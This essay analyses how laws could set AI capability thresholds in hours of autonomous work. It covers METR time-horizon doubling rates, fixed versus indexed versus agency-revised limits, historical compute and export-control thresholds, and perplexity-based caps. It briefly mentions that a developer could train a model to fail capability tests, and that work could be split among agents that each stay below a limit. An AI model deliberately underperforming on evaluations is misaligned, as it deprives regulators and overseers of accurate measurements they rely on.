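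In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the trend to TH2's longer tasks. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. A law that relied on a published doubling time would have to specify the task suite and the starting date, because both affect the figure.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

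If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the time before the leading system reaches a fixed limit:

lifetime of the limit = d × log₂(L / H)

Here L is the limit, H is the longest horizon on the starting date, d is the doubling time, and log₂(L / H) is the number of doublings between H and L. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or 21 months if the doubling time is seven months and about 11 months if it is 3.6 months. The table's starting date is late November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

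| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Leading system reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | August 2027 |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | April 2027 |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | December 2026 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | October 2026 |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 |

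The 131-day trend predicted the work-week horizons well, and METR had published it in January 2026, ten months before reporting them. The 3.6-month figure's success in the table doesn't test it, because the figure is partly based on the November results. A legislature that had relied on the 2025 paper would have expected its limit to last until the summer of 2027.

Choosing a higher limit gains little time, because each doubling of the limit adds only one doubling time. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a legislature that picked 400 hours instead of 40 would gain about a year. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start after 18 months, and at that pace leading horizons would grow 32-fold in the meantime. If the leading systems are at 40 hours when such a law passes, a limit just above them on the day it takes effect would have to be about 1,300 hours.

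The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour limit would have lasted another ten and a half months if the true horizon was at the bottom of that range, but the model had already passed the limit if the horizon was at the top.

An expert's forecast can change in less time than most legislatures would need to draft a bill. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By 5 March, seven weeks later and after a single new model, Cotra expected more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. If the leading systems' horizon were about 40 hours in November and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly 50 hours by the end of the year, between the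 two forecasts.

The doubling time could also shorten further. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. If horizons began to double twice as fast, every lifetime in the formula would halve, and a 160-hour limit set when the leading systems were at 40 hours would last less than four months instead of seven.

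A limit measured on companies' own work would last much longer. By Naam's ratios, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Reaching 40 hours would take 7.6 more doublings, or more than two years even at 3.6 months each. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Systems may therefore have already reached a 40-hour limit, or may not reach it before 2029, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

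### Leading systems and dangerous ones

Whether a short lifetime is a problem depends on the line's purpose. A legislature might want to single out the few most advanced systems of the day because nobody yet knows what they can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* attributes this aim to the threshold of 10^26 training operations in President Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047. The most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25, so the capabilities of a model above the line would have been unknown. A line with this purpose fails when ordinary products pass it, because regulators then spend their time on well-understood systems.

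A legislature might instead want to mark the point where a particular danger begins. An engineer who posts a 20-ton limit on a bridge doesn't raise it just because trucks have become heavier. This kind of threshold has no effect until a system reaches it, so a 40-hour threshold starts to take effect when the leading systems pass it, even if that happens within a year.

Raising a danger line to keep pace with the industry would defeat its purpose. Suppose a law set a 40-hour line in November 2026, on evidence that research acceleration begins at about that level, and then raised the number with METR's trend. By November 2027 the line would be at 400 hours. The systems that prompted the law would be exempt, and so would systems several times more capable, although the danger had not changed.

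An engineer has good reason to change a bridge's posted weight limit after repairs or a better calculation of its strength. A regulator could likewise raise a danger threshold when safeguards improve, and should lower it if the danger turns out to begin at a shorter horizon. The regulator would also have to restate the threshold whenever testers replace the task suite, because the same number of hours may reflect a different level of ability on the new suite.

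Rules meant to keep AI systems as supervised tools belong mostly with the danger lines, because an agent that can work unsupervised for a week doesn't become more of a tool when its competitors can do the same. The legislature would have to accept that the rule will soon cover many products. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a developer six months behind the leader has a horizon about a third as long, but its systems cross the same line six months later. A regulator that starts with three companies to supervise could have a dozen within a year or two.

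### A number fixed in the statute

A fixed threshold is the easiest kind to understand and the hardest for a regulator to weaken, since only the legislature can change it. But if it is meant to single out leading systems, its coverage grows as horizons lengthen, until the law applies to almost everyone.

Laws based on training compute already face this problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number added each year to grow. Time horizons have recently grown faster than training compute, so a fixed horizon threshold would probably cover many models sooner.

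A fixed number can also become too lenient. The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At 2024 prices, any model above the compute threshold would also have been above the cost threshold. But computing gets cheaper, and in time a developer could have trained a model with far more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

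American export controls on supercomputers had the same problem for longer. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the first limit, and *Legal Considerations* recounts that the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry. In January 2001 the administration raised the limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, and a year later the Bush administration raised it to 190,000.

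Officials had meant these controls to keep machines that could help design weapons away from potential enemies. A computer of a given speed was no less useful for designing weapons in 2002 than in 1992, but by then it was an ordinary product that buyers could get elsewhere. The government in effect stopped basing the limit on danger and started basing it on what the market offered. It may have had little choice, since a control on something freely available abroad mostly penalizes domestic sellers. A horizon limit in one country would face the same pressure once foreign companies, or developers who publish their models for anyone to download, offered systems above it.

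Eventually the MTOPS measure itself became outdated, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. One reason was that buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a powerful system. A company could get around a horizon limit in much the same way, by dividing a long project among agents that each stay below it.

### A number that moves by a formula

A statute could index the threshold so that it rises on a schedule without a new vote, for example by doubling every seven months. If the schedule is wrong, the limit will be far off within a couple of years. If a limit began level with the leading system and doubled every seven months while horizons doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about a ninth of the leading system's horizon after two years. If the limit doubled every 89 days instead, it would be about three times that horizon and cover no systems.

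The formula could avoid forecasting by setting the line relative to the leading system. Kumar and Manning tested this idea for compute, with a line that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier number than under fixed lines. The equivalent for horizons might cover any system with at least a quarter of the longest measured horizon, which means any system less than about seven months behind the leader.

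Such a rule would suit a regulator that wants a constant workload, but each company's legal status would depend on its competitors. A developer with a 12-hour system would escape its duties when a rival released a 50-hour one. When METR corrected Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12, the line for everyone else would have dropped from about 3.6 hours to 3. In the spring of 2026, when METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, the formula would have had no dependable input. The rule would also always cover the leading group and no one else, whether the systems on the market were all harmless or all dangerous.

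American chemical regulation offers another way to base a threshold on what regulators don't yet know. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list as new, and regulates new substances separately. *Legal Considerations* applies the same idea to AI models, which would leave the "frontier" category once regulators understood them. A law could cover any system whose horizon is more than, say, twice the longest among systems the regulator has evaluated in depth. The line would then rise only as fast as the regulator learned, and the law would cover more systems if the regulator were short of staff. Developers would have a reason to help the regulator learn quickly, but also to lobby for shallow evaluations.

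A danger line can sensibly be indexed to the ability of a reference system. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform as well as a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the amount of compute that triggered the law would have fallen, while the level of ability stayed fixed. A horizon law could also use a reference system to adjust its limit when testers change task suites. For example, a limit set at GPT-5's level of ability would have risen when METR moved to TH1.1, because GPT-5's measured horizon rose.

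The regulator would need to keep a working copy of the reference system. METR left many older models off TH1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others would have needed a substantially different scaffold. A reference system from 2025 might also fail nearly every task on a suite built for 2028. The regulator would then have to link the suites through a chain of newer systems, each adding measurement error.

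### A number that an agency may revise

A legislature could instead write the purpose into the statute and let a regulator set the hours. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 compute figure, and add benchmarks and indicators, by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted in a law. Parliament and the Council of member governments have three months to object and can extend that by three more. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure by applying the criteria in Annex XIII, which include autonomy. If it adopted a horizon in hours as an indicator, it could later change the number by another delegated act. But horizons could nearly double during even the initial three months for objections.

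California chose a weaker form of updating in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model by 10^26 training operations. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as a bill. An annual review may be enough for a transparency law, where covering a few extra companies does little harm. It would be slow for a horizon limit, since at the recent pace horizons grow tenfold between reviews. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

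American federal agencies can take much longer. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect and answer public comments, publish the final rule, and wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years, plus several more months if the White House reviews the rule's economic effects. At the recent pace, horizons would grow nearly sixfold during even a nine-month rulemaking. Congress can shorten these steps or set a deadline, and an agency can skip some of them for good cause. The Commerce Department did this in October 2023, when it waived the waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

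Courts are another obstacle. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. A federal court upheld the rule in 2011 because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. If Congress regulated "highly autonomous AI systems" and the agency decided on its own that this meant a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer could ask a judge to decide independently whether the phrase covers its product. The statute should therefore state explicitly that the agency may set the number of hours. It should also let the agency change the task suite, success rate and test budget, because changing only the number would be little use once AI systems could complete nearly every task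 in the suite.

A broader power to update the threshold gives a legislature more reason to worry about misuse. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of AI policy, because any threshold eventually goes out of date. They write that updating is difficult because companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that agencies will stretch the law, and agencies may lack the expertise. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, a named updater with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause that limits what an update may do. One of their sample clauses would allow updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially raise a specified risk.

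A purpose clause could specify in advance whether a time-horizon line marks a danger or marks the leading systems. If it marks a danger, the clause could let the agency raise the line only on evidence that systems below the new number don't pose that danger, and forbid it to treat the number of affected companies as a reason. That rule would have blocked most of the changes to the supercomputer limit, whether or not those changes were wise. If the line marks leading systems, the clause could require the agency to keep the number of covered developers roughly the same.

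The statute also needs a default rule in case the agency never updates the line. Under SB 1047, the original compute figure would have stayed in force if the state agency had missed its 2027 deadline. That default suits a line meant to mark dangerous capability, because the protection stays in place even if the agency does nothing. If the line is meant to cover only the leading systems, the same default would extend coverage to ordinary products as they improve, so the line should expire unless the agency renews it. A law that serves both purposes would work better with two numbers, each with its own rule for updating, than with one number whose meaning changes as systems pass it.

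### Limits that rise with safeguards

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's statement doesn't set a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

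OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure. It reflects how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the next two words in a sentence probabilities of one half and one eighth, and both words turn out to be right. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is one quarter, and perplexity is one divided by that mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers reduce in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) had argued that developers should compare models on this measure, and he published the company's own scores as a first step.

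A developer can measure perplexity during training, before a finished agent exists, and without timing people or inventing month-long tasks. A perplexity limit could therefore stop a model at an earlier stage than a horizon test can. But perplexity has no human reference point, while OpenAI's proposed limits are relative to people. A horizon compares agents with people directly, and a fixed horizon limit would loosen as human abilities grew if testers timed people who work with AI tools. Those people would finish tasks faster, so every system's horizon would shrink. Some systems would then drop below the limit without anyone having shown that safeguards had improved.

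Perplexity's main weakness is that it can stay almost the same while time horizons grow many times longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, chiefly reinforcement learning. GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, has a horizon about 60 times as long as the original GPT-4's on TH1.1. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have permitted all of that increase. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare.

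Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, or 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace, because developers under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training, and doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If growth in horizons slowed by the same proportion, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about seven months, roughly the doubling time in the 2025 paper.

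Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argued that, as the basis for a limit, loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that occur in real text, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. A time horizon avoids the objections about missed capabilities and reinforcement learning because it tests the finished system, whatever training produced it. A developer could still game it by training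 a model to fail the tasks.

The two kinds of measure have also disagreed about the pace of progress. OpenAI's perplexity scores show a recent break from the earlier trend, while two capability indices don't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, so better prediction of text needn't bring an equal gain on long tasks. If a law tied its limits to one measure, it could require developers to stop for safety checks when the other measure showed nothing unusual.

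A legislature could use both, with perplexity as an early check during pretraining and a horizon test once the developer has a working agent. Arnold and Bernardo similarly recommend compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests that track risk more closely. A model that scored unexpectedly well on perplexity would get a full horizon test sooner, and a model with an ordinary score would still need one before the developer put it to work.

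On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A waiting period doesn't depend on a capability scale, so it can't become obsolete the way a threshold in hours can. At a 3.6-month doubling time, though, the leading horizon grows by only about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks, so pauses of this length would do little to slow progress. Their value would depend on what developers test and fix before they resume.
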